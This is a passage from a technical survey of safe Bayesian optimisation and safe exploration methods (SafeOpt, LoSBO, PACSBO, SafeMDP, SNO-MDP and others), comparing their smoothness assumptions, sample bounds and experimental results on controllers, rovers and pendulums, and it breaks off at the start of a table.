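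The method also uses a weaker definition of safety, requiring only that each trial be safe with probability at least α. It accepts an action if μ + βσ is above the threshold, where Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α and Φ is the normal distribution function. For α = 0.3, β can be 0.52, so the method may try an action whose predicted value is about half a standard deviation below the threshold. For any α above 0.5, β is negative and the rule is cautious. The optimistic version, with positive β, lets the learner jump between separate safe regions, which SafeOpt can't do, but it does not provide joint safety.

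Wei and colleagues tested HdSafeBO on random functions of 1,000 variables with an effective dimension of 40. HdSafeBO used 500 evaluations, including 200 initial points, and 81% of its samples were safe. The competing methods, some of which do not aim for safe trials, reached 77% or 78%. HdSafeBO led by a wider margin in payoff, with 3.96 compared with 3.07 for LineBO, the next best. SafeOpt failed to expand its safe region from the initial points.

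In a simulation, HdSafeBO learned a policy that used hand muscles to rotate a bottle and hold it upright. The policy had 3,575 parameters, which a preliminary analysis of muscle activity had reduced to 325. None of the competing methods improved the policy when searching over all 3,575 parameters, and those that made progress with 325 were slower and tried more unsafe policies.

The method also chose spinal cord stimulation for a paraplegic patient in 504 trials over a month, starting from 132 configurations based on clinical experience. Three of its choices were unsafe and caused large leg movements, but no pain or physical damage. Control improved for seven of eight target muscles. These results are encouraging about the patient's safety, but they provide little evidence about very high dimensions because the stimulation had only 17 parameters. Clinical knowledge had also restricted the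 search beforehand, and Wei and colleagues warn that the method may make more unsafe choices in a completely unexplored problem.

### Settling for a local optimum

LB-SGD does not try to certify a region. It maximises

f(x) + η · Σᵢ ln(gᵢ(x) − hᵢ),

where the logarithms fall to minus infinity at the boundary of the safe region and so push the search away from it. The learner estimates the gradient from measurements at random settings close to the current one. It then limits its step so that the known smoothness constants guarantee the safety of the next setting. The starting point has to be safe by a positive margin.

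The number of measurements is on the order of d²σ²/ε⁷ in general. For convex problems the power of 1/ε falls to six, and for strongly convex ones to four, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, all the measurements are safe. The large powers of 1/ε come from working near the boundary. With η about equal to ε, the search takes on the order of 1/ε³ steps and may come within about ε of the boundary. There, the logarithm is so sensitive that the learner has to estimate each gᵢ to within about ε², which takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ measurements per step. Estimating the gradient from noisy values adds the factor d².

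For the cart's noise and tolerance, the general formula without constants gives 10 million measurements with ten gains, far fewer than the 306 million needed to certify the whole cube. With two gains it gives 400,000, while the grid needs 2,989. The comparison also favours LB-SGD because LB-SGD produces a more limited result and has to start a new search if the objective changes.

Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and LineBO on a quadratic problem with very little noise (σ = 0.001). With four parameters, LB-SGD already needed fewer measurements than the other two, and its runs took 0.8 seconds of computing time, compared with 213 for SafeOpt and 41 for LineBO. On a non-convex problem with four parameters, LB-SGD and LineBO performed about equally well.

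The position of the optimum mattered more in tests with up to 20 parameters. When the optimum was on the boundary of the safe region, LineBO often got stuck because only a narrow range of directions led to better safe settings, while LB-SGD continued to improve. LineBO remained efficient when the optimum was well inside the region.

LB-SGD has also trained a robot policy with about 588,400 parameters in simulation. The gradients came from a learned model of the environment, so the theorem's assumptions about noise did not hold. The policy also had to be trained on an easier task first to be safe at the start.

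## When the smoothness assumption is unknown or wrong

Every region certificate assumes something about how smooth g is, in the form of a kernel, a norm bound B or a Lipschitz constant L. Engineers rarely know these for a real system. If the learner assumes g is smoother than it is, it may try unsafe actions no matter how many measurements it takes. If it assumes g is much rougher than it is, it may need many times more measurements or never leave the seed set.

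### What each assumption does

The Gaussian process intervals rely on the kernel and B, while L extends a lower bound to neighbouring actions. Safety does not always depend on all three:

| How the learner certifies an action | Safety depends on | Full exploration depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GP interval at a certified neighbour, extended by L (SafeOpt, StageOpt) | kernel, B, L | kernel, B, L, and slow enough growth of γ |
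| GP lower bound at the action itself | kernel, B | kernel, B, and ISE's way of choosing measurements |
| Average of readings at a certified neighbour, extended by L | L | L |

All these rules also need a safe seed and a valid noise level.

Which functions a given B rules out depends on the kernel. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 0.2, the earlier example of a drop from 0.4 to −0.4 between the gains 0 and 0.1 requires a norm of at least 1.65, so B = 1 rules it out. With length scale 0.05, a norm of 0.61 is enough for the same drop, so B = 1 allows it. Overestimating the length scale is therefore as dangerous as underestimating B.

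### Why data cannot settle the question

A learner cannot establish how smooth g is from any finite set of measurements. In the running example, the learner measures at seven gains from 0 to 0.90, spaced 0.15 apart. One possible safety function is 0.4 everywhere. Another is also 0.4 at all seven gains, but dips to −0.05 halfway between 0.30 and 0.45, with a slope of 6 on either side. The readings have the same distribution under both functions, so the learner could not tell them apart even with a million readings. A finer grid leaves narrower gaps, but a steeper dip still fits into one of them.

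Only an assumption can exclude the dip. With L = 2, g can fall by at most 0.15 between neighbouring measured gains, so it stays at 0.25 or above. With length scale 0.2, a norm bound below 4.3 also excludes a dip to zero, because any function that equals 0.4 at the gains 0 and 0.15 and zero halfway between them has a norm of at least 4.3.

Data can show that an assumed constant L is too small, but they never provide an upper limit on L. For example, if g is 0.4 at gain 0 and 0.1 at gain 0.1, then L is at least 3. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* also raises a practical objection to estimating L first, because the measurements used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

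Suppose the true constant is 2 but the learner assumes 1. After 30 readings at the gain 0, the lower bound is 0.3, so the learner certifies every gain up to 0.3 instead of 0.15. If g(x) = 0.4 − 2x, all gains above 0.2 are unsafe, and at 0.3 the true value is −0.2. More readings at the gain 0 make the error worse, because the certified interval extends toward 0.4 as the lower bound approaches 0.4. The failure probability δ allows for unlucky noise, but it doesn't cover this error, which occurs in almost every run.

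### How often heuristic multipliers fail

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports that all known implementations of SafeOpt and its variants replace the rigorous β with a heuristic, usually a constant, with 2, 3 and 4 being common choices. With a valid B, the rigorous β is at least 10 for a function of norm 10.

The paper reports a test of how much this matters, using 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 10,000 data sets per function, each with 100 noisy readings. On average, a function left the band of two standard deviations at one or more points in 27% of its data sets. This rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so some functions must have left the band in most of their data sets and others rarely.

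An invalid interval does harm only if the learner acts on it. The paper therefore tests SafeOpt itself, with 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions. It compares SafeOpt using β = 2 with Real-β-SafeOpt, which is the original algorithm with a rigorous multiplier computed from the data and δ = 0.01. In the table, performance is how far the recommended action's payoff exceeds the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible.

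| Setting (true norm 10) | Never got started | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The paper emphasises the worst function, which was chosen because it produced many violations. This is a fair test of a guarantee meant to cover every function of the stated norm, but the average is a better guide to a typical problem. In the row for B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below the permitted 1%, but more than an eighth of the runs on one function were unsafe.

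The kernel can also be wrong. When the assumed length scale was four times the true one, Real-β-SafeOpt became unsafe even though it used the correct B for the true kernel. The paper reports that 12.57% of runs were unsafe overall and 9.43% for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function cannot fail less often than the average. When the assumed length scale was a fifth of the true one, the algorithm performed worse. Using a squared-exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made hardly any difference as long as the length scale was right.

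A user could adjust β until the violations stop, but every violation during that tuning would be a real accident. The paper concludes that SafeOpt, as people use it, produces cautious behaviour but doesn't enforce a hard safety constraint.

### Certifying from a slope and a noise bound

Real-β-SafeOpt keeps its guarantee when B is a valid upper bound on the norm. But in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive such a bound from what they know about a system. Mathematicians can write the norm in several ways, for instance as an energy that penalises rapid oscillations, but nobody knows how an unknown function oscillates. Calculations from its values at finitely many points generally give only lower bounds on the norm. A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret because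 it is a maximum slope, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), assumes a known L and a number E that no measurement error exceeds in size. After a reading y at the action x, it certifies every action x′ with

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true value g(x) is at least y − E, so the Lipschitz assumption implies that x′ is safe. This is certain if L and E are valid. The Gaussian process only helps choose the next measurement, so a wrong kernel or multiplier β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. Users can even change β during a run.

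Suppose the cart's errors never exceed E = 0.1. A reading at a gain where g = 0.4 then gives a lower bound between 0.2 and 0.4, which certifies a further 0.1 to 0.2 of the gain interval. A learner that always measures at the edge covers the whole gain interval with between five and ten readings. The earlier plan took 322, mostly because it narrowed every confidence interval to the tolerance of 0.1. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, a learner that took two readings at a time and accepted shorter steps would need about 25.

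LoSBO's advantage shrinks near the threshold because it relies on single readings instead of averaging out the noise. The paper recommends setting E to twice the largest possible error. Otherwise, a safe action near the threshold may produce a reading below it and trigger a false alarm. With E = 0.2 in the cart example, readings at gains where g is below 0.1 can't certify anything new. In principle, the method can't be used with normally distributed noise, since no finite E is valid.

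In the same comparison as the table above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, reached a performance of 90.90% and failed to get started in 0.018% of runs. But the experiments computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added a 10% margin. The results therefore apply when a good L is already available, and the experiments didn't test how easily an engineer could find one.

LoSBO also has no theorem on full exploration. SafeOpt's proof relies on narrow confidence intervals to certify new actions, but LoSBO certifies them only from the readings themselves. The Gaussian process may therefore be nearly certain about an action's value before any reading there is high enough to extend the safe region. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* suggests that LoSBO may fail to explore properly in some cases, although this did not happen in its experiments.

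### Several constraints on a test vehicle

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extend LoSBO to several safety functions, each with its own L and E. They used the extended algorithm, MCLoSBO, to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. After each lap of the test track, they measured how closely the car had followed its target path and the value of each safety function. They suggest estimating the Lipschitz constants through a sensitivity analysis or from simulation data.

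In simulation, MCLoSBO performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC. On the real vehicle, it improved the initial controller, and the vehicle didn't leave the track or violate any other constraint. This suggests engineers can choose workable constants for such a system, although a successful run doesn't prove the constants were valid everywhere.

The printed certification rule has an error that matters for safety. It combines the latest reading with every certified setting, not just the one where the car took that reading. If a reading at gain 0 gave a lower bound of 0.3, the formula would also certify gains 0.15 beyond a certified gain of 0.5, where g might be close to the threshold. An implementation should follow the proof, which covers only settings near the latest measurement.

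### Estimating the norm from the readings

Another approach keeps the norm bound but estimates it during the run. The norm of the Gaussian process mean is an obvious estimate, but it tends to be too low because, when the data are noise-free, the mean has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through the same points.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, correct for this in several steps:

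1. They train a neural network to predict a function's norm from the norm of the mean and the density of the measurements. The training data come from artificial functions whose norms they know.
2. During the run, the algorithm draws many random functions that agree with the readings up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of kernels, and its norm is easy to compute.
3. It averages these norms and adds a margin for sampling error, using Hoeffding's inequality.
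4. It accepts the network's prediction as B if it is at least this large. Otherwise it draws more functions and, after a maximum number, raises the prediction by a safety factor.

Tokmak and colleagues prove that B is at least the true norm with probability 1 − δ, assuming that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. Under this assumption, δ covers only the error from drawing finitely many functions on a computer. More computing time could make that error as small as desired without new experiments, but it would not reduce the risk that the real function is rougher than the simulated ones and the assumption is therefore false.

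In an example with a true norm of 1, B had to reach 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The algorithm also estimates separate norms near the existing measurements, where g may be smoother than on the whole domain. In a test on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, it tuned two controller gains without a failure over 15 samples. The paper leaves a safety proof for the complete algorithm to later work.

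Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give that proof under a different assumption, that at every round the true norm behaves like one more independent draw from the distribution that produces the simulated norms. The algorithm sorts the simulated norms and discards some of the largest. In the experiments it drew 1,000 functions and could discard about 78 of them, so B was the larger of roughly the 92nd percentile of the simulated norms and the neural network's prediction. With 99% confidence over the simulated draws, B is large enough with probability at least 90%. When δ = 0.01, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

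The algorithm doesn't need a separate L, because a norm bound limits how much g can change between two actions:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ B · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

For the cart, with B = 1 and length scale 0.2, a lower bound of 0.3 at gain 0 certifies gains up to 0.06, compared with 0.15 for L = 2.

### Results on simulators and a pendulum

The 2025 algorithm first had to estimate the norms of 200 artificial functions. The norms ranged from 1 to 10, and the algorithm underestimated two of them (1%), well within the permitted 10%. But the test functions were random sums of kernels, so they resembled the functions in the simulator.

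Tokmak and colleagues then trained policies for six simulated systems and altered the simulators, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. Each method started from a policy that was safe but no longer optimal and learned a constant correction to its actions, with one to eight parameters. The new algorithm improved the reward on every system without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when B was small, and usually explored little or stopped early when B was large.

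On the two systems with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt made little progress even with a small B, because its grid was too coarse. The new algorithm divides the space into small cubes around earlier measurements and uses a separate grid in each. Its success on these systems is therefore evidence for local search as well as for norm estimation. The cubes also complicate the guarantee, because the proof applies the theorem to each cube separately. After 30 rounds with three cubes per measurement there are 90 cubes, and if each norm bound may fail with probability 10%, a union bound cannot guarantee that they all hold with any positive probability.

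On a real Furuta pendulum, the algorithm tuned two gains in 30 rounds and tried only safe settings. Even if these rounds had been independent trials of a single policy, 30 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence.

### Is the new assumption easier to justify?

The random functions contain choices by the user. Each has N kernel terms, and the algorithm draws most of the coefficients uniformly between −a and a. The remaining t coefficients make the function fit the t readings. Without noise, every such function is the sum of the smoothest function s through the readings and a random part that is zero at all measured actions. The average squared norm is therefore

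‖s‖² + (N − t) · (a²/3) · v,

where v is the average remaining variance of the Gaussian process over the domain, with k(x, x) = 1. The data determine s, while the user's choice of N and a determines how much roughness the algorithm adds in the gaps.

Before the learner has much data, v is close to 1 and the user's settings largely determine the estimate. With N = 500 and a = 1, as in the 2025 experiments on the full domain, the typical norm is about 12.9, which exceeds the norm of every test function, so these settings were cautious from the start. With N = 100 and a = 0.04, the typical norm is about 0.23. Tokmak and colleagues used these smaller settings in a PACSBO test on a function of norm 2, and the run stayed safe. They note, however, that with such a small value of a, B can depend on the neural network's prediction alone, which has no guarantee.

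As the learner takes more readings, v falls and the data matter more. But a safe learner cannot take readings in the uncertified part of the domain, where a dip would be most dangerous. Local estimates reduce this problem by leaving out distant regions, though they could still miss a narrow dip between two measured actions.

The assumption made by Tokmak and colleagues is therefore no easier to verify than a known B, and they acknowledge that it amounts to a prior on the unknown function. Its practical advantage is that an engineer can look at the simulated functions and judge whether the real one might be rougher, which is hard to do with a number such as B = 5. Where physics or a good simulator gives a bound on the slope, L is easier to defend than either B or this assumption.

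### The price of caution

A user who doubts B or L can choose a larger value. If the learner assumes L = 4 for the cart instead of 2, each step covers 0.075 instead of 0.15. It then needs 51 readings at each of 14 gains, which raises the total number of readings from 322 to 714. With ten gains to tune, doubling L multiplies the number of settings in the grid by 1,024.

Too large an L can also stop the expansion early. In the sloping version of the cart problem, with a tolerance of 0.1, the certified set ends at 0.57 when L = 2, at 0.53 when L = 4 and at 0.21 when L = 20. With any L above 30, the learner never leaves the seed, because the first step is shorter than the grid spacing of 0.01.

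Overstating B widens the intervals. The next table shows how many readings are needed at one gain to narrow its interval to a width of 0.1, when the intervals must be valid at all gains and after every reading. The regulariser λ equals the noise variance, 0.01.

| Assumed B | Readings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96 |
| 2 | 142 |
| 5 | 328 |
| 10 | 802 |
| 20 | 2,360 |

At a gain that has been measured, a smaller regulariser avoids most of these extra readings, because it reduces the shrinkage that B has to allow for. With λ = 0.0001, B = 10 needs 120 readings instead of 802. A large regulariser may partly explain why Real-β-SafeOpt performed poorly in its comparison with LoSBO. In the standard settings for that comparison, errors never exceeded 0.01, but the model assumed a noise variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. With B = 10, the interval at the measured action is then ±1.03 after one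 reading. A variance of 0.0001 would have reduced it to ±0.14.

When the learner certifies by GP lower bounds alone, no regulariser helps at actions it has not measured. In the earlier example, a learner that knew g only at the gain 0 could certify gains up to 0.04 with a multiplier of 2. With a multiplier of 10, it could certify gains only up to 0.008, so on a grid with spacing 0.01 it would never begin to expand the safe region.

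### When the constraint drifts

A safety function can also change over time, for example as the cart's brakes wear. Suppose g can change by up to 0.001 per run. Averaging more readings reduces the noise but includes older readings that are out of date. At a single gain, with δ = 0.05, averaging the latest 42 readings gives the narrowest interval, ±0.062. The tolerance of 0.1 requires ±0.05, which the learner cannot reach with any number of readings. If the drift is half as fast, 67 readings are just enough.

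Certificates also expire when g changes over time. A lower bound of 0.3 at the gain 0 falls to zero after 300 runs without new readings there. A gain at the end of a step has a lower bound of zero, so its certificate lapses on the next run. The learner can no longer intersect new intervals with old ones, as StageOpt does, and even the seed may become unsafe. The learner has to keep measuring for as long as anyone uses the region, so no fixed number of samples completes the certification. A Gaussian process can use older readings by taking time as an extra input, but this requires an assumption about how fast g changes, which finite data cannot verify either.

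## Reinforcement learning with known transitions and unknown safe states

In the problems so far, the learner could try any certified action next, whatever it had tried before. A rover exploring a planet can't, because it has to drive to a place before it can measure there, and every place on the way must also be safe. Reinforcement learning models such problems with states and transitions between them. In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, and a known function f(s, a) gives the next state when the learner takes action a in state s. The safety function g is still unknown but now depends on the state, and the learner may visit only states where g(s) ≥ h.

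### Safe states that are traps

A safe state can still end the exploration if every way out of it leads to an unsafe one. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore let the learner enter a new state only if

- the readings and the Lipschitz constant certify the state as safe;
- the learner can reach it in one move from a state it may already visit;
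- the learner can get back from it to the states it may already visit, passing only through certified states.

The last condition is returnability. Suppose a rover is already allowed to visit states A and B, the threshold is 0, and the rover knows g exactly.

| State | g | Possible next states | May the rover enter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | A, B | yes, seed |
| B | 0.4 | A, C, E | yes, seed |
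| C | 0.3 | D | no, its only exit is unsafe |
| D | −0.2 | A | no, it is unsafe |
| E | 0.3 | A | yes |

C could be the floor of a crater and D its steep wall. C is as safe as E, but a rover at C would be trapped. Even if it could wait there forever without harm, it would learn nothing more about the rest of the terrain.

To find the returnable states, let X be the set of states the rover may already visit and S the set of certified states. One step of the calculation gives

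ret(S, X) = X ∪ {s in S : f(s, a) is in X for some action a},

and the learner repeats it with the enlarged set in place of X until nothing changes. Here X = {A, B} and S = {A, B, C, E}. The first step adds E, and the second adds nothing, because C leads only to D. If D were safe and certified, the first step would add D and E, and the second would add C. The rover could then enter C, but it would have to certify D beforehand from readings taken elsewhere. Before any one-way move, the learner needs evidence about the states beyond it.

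The reachable safe set now contains only states the learner can add by repeated steps that meet all three conditions. In the example, this set is {A, B, E} when g is known exactly.

### SafeMDP

The algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, SafeMDP, applies these conditions to the confidence bounds of a Gaussian process. In each round, the learner

1. certifies states with SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule, starting only from states it may visit;
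2. adds the certified states that are one move away and returnable to those it may visit;
3. picks the expander with the widest interval for g among the states it may visit;
4. takes the shortest path there through certified states and measures g.

The learner must be able to travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed set. A seed set with only one state meets this condition if some action leads from that state back to itself. Every state added later has a certified path from the seed set and another back to it, so the learner can get from any state it may visit to any other. Step 4 therefore always has a solution.

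Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the learner visits is safe and, after at most t* measurements, the learner is allowed to visit the whole reachable safe set. As in the expansion theorem for StageOpt, t* is about C₁β²γ|R̄₀(S₀)|/ε², although R̄₀(S₀) is often smaller here because it excludes traps. If we count the wide intervals over the whole run, as before, the product becomes a sum, C₁β²γ/ε² + |R̄₀(S₀)|.

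The stopping rule as printed can end a run too early. The algorithm stops when there are no expanders left, but step 2 adds only states that are one move away. If one precise reading at the seed certifies all ten cells of a corridor, no uncertified state remains, and the algorithm stops while the rover may still visit only two of the ten. An implementation should repeat steps 1 and 2 until the set stops growing before it checks the rule.

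### A rover on Mars terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with one state per square metre. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the safety threshold allowed only 25°, a rise of 0.47 metres per cell. Driving downhill was always allowed, so the rover could enter a crater that it couldn't climb out of. Safety depended on the move as well as the state, so the algorithm treats each state-action pair as an extra state. With 8,400 cells and four actions, this gives up to 33,600 pairs.

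Each algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe move. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, stayed out of the crater and made no unsafe moves. A version without the returnability condition soon got stuck. A version that checked only returnability drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did random exploration. A version that measured the most uncertain state anywhere in the certified region, instead of the most uncertain expander, was safe but explored only a small part of the area.

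The number of measurements was small partly because the readings were precise. The noise in a height reading had a standard deviation of 0.075 metres, which gives 0.106 metres for the difference between two independent readings. On flat ground the margin of 0.47 metres is more than four times that. The kernel's length scale of 14.5 metres also meant that each reading improved the model's estimates over a large area. But the researchers had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration, and they fixed β at 2, which aims at safety in each iteration rather than jointly across all iterations, so the result doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

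### The steps between measurements

The theorem's bound covers only measurements, not the steps the rover takes between them. Turchetta and colleagues note that there are typically far more steps than measurements. The algorithm always goes to the most uncertain expander, however far away it is.

Suppose a rover is in a corridor of 100 cells, only the two end cells are expanders, and each needs 46 readings. After each reading at one end, the interval at the other end is wider, so the rover drives there for its next reading. It takes 92 readings and 9,009 steps in total. If it took all 46 readings at one end before driving to the other, it would need only 99 steps. Both plans have the same sample complexity in the theorem, but the first could wear out the rover.

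Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, count steps instead. Their bound has the same form as SafeMDP's, with an extra factor of the diameter D, the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. In the corridor, D is 99.

As printed, the definition of the diameter D allows routes through unsafe states, so D can be too small. On a grid of 40 × 30 cells, opposite corners are 68 moves apart, but if the safe cells form a single winding corridor, the safe route can take more than 600 moves. The definition should use only routes inside the certified region.

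The printed confidence intervals also need a correction, because Wachi and Sui use the square root of the multiplier from Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem. When the theorem requires ±5 standard deviations, their intervals cover only ±2.2 standard deviations, so the safety guarantee doesn't follow. Using the full multiplier restores the guarantee and changes the β in their bound to β².

### Safety first, then reward

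SafeMDP explores but doesn't optimize for reward. Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP applies StageOpt's two phases to problems with states. The learner first expands the certified region as in SafeMDP. It then stays inside that region and plans as if every reward were at the upper end of its confidence interval, so it visits promising states until it has estimated their rewards well enough.

The value of a policy is its total discounted reward, and V_max is the highest value possible. With high probability, the policy's value is within

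V_max · (δ + Σ/R_max)

of the best safe value in all but t* steps, where t* is the bound for the safety phase, R_max is the highest reward per step and Σ measures the remaining uncertainty about rewards. Σ falls roughly as 1/√t*. The user can't choose this tolerance freely, because it follows from δ and the length of the safety phase. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows a loss of 5% of V_max even if the learner knows all rewards exactly.

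Certifying the whole region can waste many steps if the rewards at its far end are low. Wachi and Sui therefore add a rule for ending the safety phase early, called ES². The learner imagines the case most favourable to further exploration:

- every state that might still be safe is safe;
- rewards outside the certified region are at their upper bounds;
- rewards inside it are at their lower bounds.

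It computes the best policy for this case. If that policy, started from any state in the certified region, never leaves the region, the safety phase ends.

For example, a rover at the edge of the region can step into an uncertified state and stay there, for a reward of at most 0.5 per step. It can also go back through two states with a reward of 0.2 each to a third, where it can stay and collect at least 0.6 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving is worth at most 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and going back is worth at least 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.24. If the same is true along the rest of the edge, the rover can stop exploring. If the upper bound on the reward outside were 0.55 per step, leaving could be worth 5.5 and the rover would continue exploring.

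The near-optimality theorem still holds with early stopping, but with the actual stopping time in place of t*. Ending the phase after a quarter of the time roughly doubles Σ, so the learner saves steps but gets a weaker guarantee about reward. The learner also loses SafeMDP's guarantee of certifying the whole reachable safe set.

A second rule, P-ES², stops sooner because it accounts for the chance that an uncertified state is unsafe. Its formula treats each move into a state as succeeding with the probability p that the state is safe, and otherwise ending in an imaginary state with no reward. The formula applies p at every step, although a state that is safe once is always safe. If p = 0.5, the reward is 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.9, staying in the state is worth 4.5 on average, but the formula gives 0.82. The rule may therefore stop too early, and Wachi and Sui don't claim near-optimality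 for it.

The table compares the algorithms on 40 × 30 cells of Mars terrain. It gives the reward each collected over the whole run, as a share of what a learner with full knowledge would collect.

| Algorithm | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| An earlier algorithm that explores and collects rewards together | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
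| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No algorithm took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, the staged learner did worse than the learner that did not separate the two tasks, so the advantage of staging in this test depended on knowing when to end the first phase.

### Continuous motion

A car or a drone moves through a continuum of states, so a bound that depends on the number of states is useless for it. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that does not depend on that number. In its setting, the equations of motion are known and may be nonlinear, while the safety function g is unknown and has threshold 0.

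Before each measurement, the learner plans a trajectory that starts in a known safe set, returns to it within a time T, and stays in states whose GP lower bound is at least zero. The trajectory must also pass through a point where the interval for g is at least ε wide, and the learner measures there. The learner stops when no such trajectory exists.

The learner measures only where the interval is at least ε wide, so the number of measurements n is at most C₁β²γ/ε² by the earlier count of wide intervals. With σ = ε = 0.1 this is 173 × β²γ, compared with 17,700 × β²γ from the expansion theorem for the cart with 101 gains. The learner doesn't have to measure at the most uncertain point, so it can choose a closer one and save travel time. If moving between any two points of the known safe set takes at most T_c, the whole exploration takes at most n(T + T_c). With T = 20 seconds, T_c = 10 seconds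 and 1,000 measurements, this limit is a little over eight hours.

Prajapat and colleagues also prove that exploration is complete up to ε, even though they certify states using only GP lower bounds. Such a proof was missing for SafeOpt's simpler rule. When the learner stops, every confidence interval for g in the region it can visit is narrower than ε. The lower bound is continuous, so it is zero on the edge of the certified region, and g is therefore below ε there. A path on which g stays at or above ε can't cross that edge. This argument fails on a grid, because the lower bound can jump from positive to negative between neighbouring states.

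The result rests on several assumptions:

- g has a bounded RKHS norm, and β²γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements.
- The system starts in a safe set where it can remain indefinitely, such as a parking position.
- The regions it can reach and return from have no isolated curves and no parts that touch at a single point.
- The system can get arbitrarily close to the edge of the certified region and still turn back.

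A pendulum that can only swing anticlockwise violates the last assumption. The pendulum has to approach an obstacle to learn about it, and by then it can no longer avoid a collision. Cars, wheeled robots and drones usually satisfy the assumption because they can manoeuvre in any direction locally.

For Matérn kernels, known bounds on γ guarantee the growth condition only if d, the number of variables on which g depends, is below 2ν, although Prajapat and colleagues regard the condition as unrestrictive. A continuous domain has no finite grid that could guarantee it instead. For a car avoiding fixed obstacles, g may depend only on the two coordinates of the car's position, in which case the bounds guarantee the condition for ν = 2.5. The printed multiplier has the same mismatch with the regulariser as StageOpt's, and its noise term is about 3.5 times too small when σ = 0.1.

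### Random transitions

A rover on sand may skid and end up somewhere unplanned. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, February 2026) extends GoOSE's goal-directed approach to such random transitions when their probabilities are known. In its version for finitely many states, the learner must be able to return with probability one and with no chance of entering an uncertified state on the way.

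Suppose the rover's move from E in the five-state example leads to A with probability 0.9 and slips into C with probability 0.1. A single check would let E pass, because C is itself safe and the rover can return directly to A. The algorithm repeats the check to catch this case. The first pass removes C, which has no safe exit. The second pass removes E, because the rover may slip from there into C. The rover may then visit only A and B.

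The algorithm also checks that the rover can reach a state safely. If the rover could slip into C while moving from B towards E, the algorithm rules out the move, even if E has a reliable way back.

Even a guaranteed return can take very many steps, so bounding the total number of steps would require a lower limit on the transition probabilities, as in the certificates for reaching a target with probability one. Shinde and colleagues describe how the safe set grows but do not bound the number of measurements or steps.

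For continuous states, the method assumes normally distributed noise, so a move could in principle end anywhere. It therefore estimates the mean and standard deviation of g over the possible endpoints and tests a confidence bound based on them. It also drops the returnability condition, so the robot may get stuck. If it does, the method can lower the multiplier on the standard deviation by 1% at a time until a new state passes or the multiplier reaches a minimum. After 69 reductions, a multiplier of 2 falls to about 1, and the chance that a normal variable lies beyond the bound rises from 2.3% to 16%.

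### Replacing the Gaussian process

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so 300 readings take about 216 times as long as 50. This is a problem for a rover with a small processor. The September 2026 paper *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but uses a Nadaraya–Watson estimate of g(s), which is a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance λ of s. The learner stores three running totals for each state and updates only the totals for states near a new reading, so the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data.

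If all n readings within the distance λ have equal weight, the interval for g(s) extends on either side of the average by

Lλ + (σ/n) · √(2(1 + n) · ln((2|S|/δ)√(1 + n))),

where |S| is the number of states. The formula requires a Lipschitz constant but no RKHS norm. The second term shrinks as readings accumulate. The first never does, because a reading taken at a distance λ may differ from g(s) by Lλ however often the learner repeats it.

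If N nearby readings are enough to narrow an interval to the required width, the safety phase now ends after at most D|S|N steps, where D is the length of the longest shortest path inside the certified region. This bound no longer contains the information gain, so it is finite for any kernel and dimension. But it again contains the number of states, |S|, which on a grid grows exponentially with the dimension.

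The paper's simulated grid has 400 states, with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. The next table gives the number of measurements each bound requires for intervals of full width 0.2. The two figures for Gaussian processes assume B = 1 and the smallest possible information gain, so they are minimums.

| Type of interval and count | Measurements |
|---|---|
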